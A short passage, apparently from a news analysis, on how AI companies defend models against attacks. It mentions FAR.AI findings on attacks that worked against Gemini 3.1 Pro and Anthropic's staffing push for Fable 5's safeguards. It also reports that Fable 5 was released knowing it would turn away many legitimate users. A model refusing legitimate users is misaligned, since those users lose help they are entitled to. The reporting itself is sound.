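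The commenter offered no evidence and admitted not having read most of the paper. But FAR.AI's later findings are consistent with the claim, since rival companies already used defences against the kinds of attack that worked against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's preparations for Fable 5 give an idea of the effort and drawbacks involved. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It then released a model that it knew would turn away many legitimate users.
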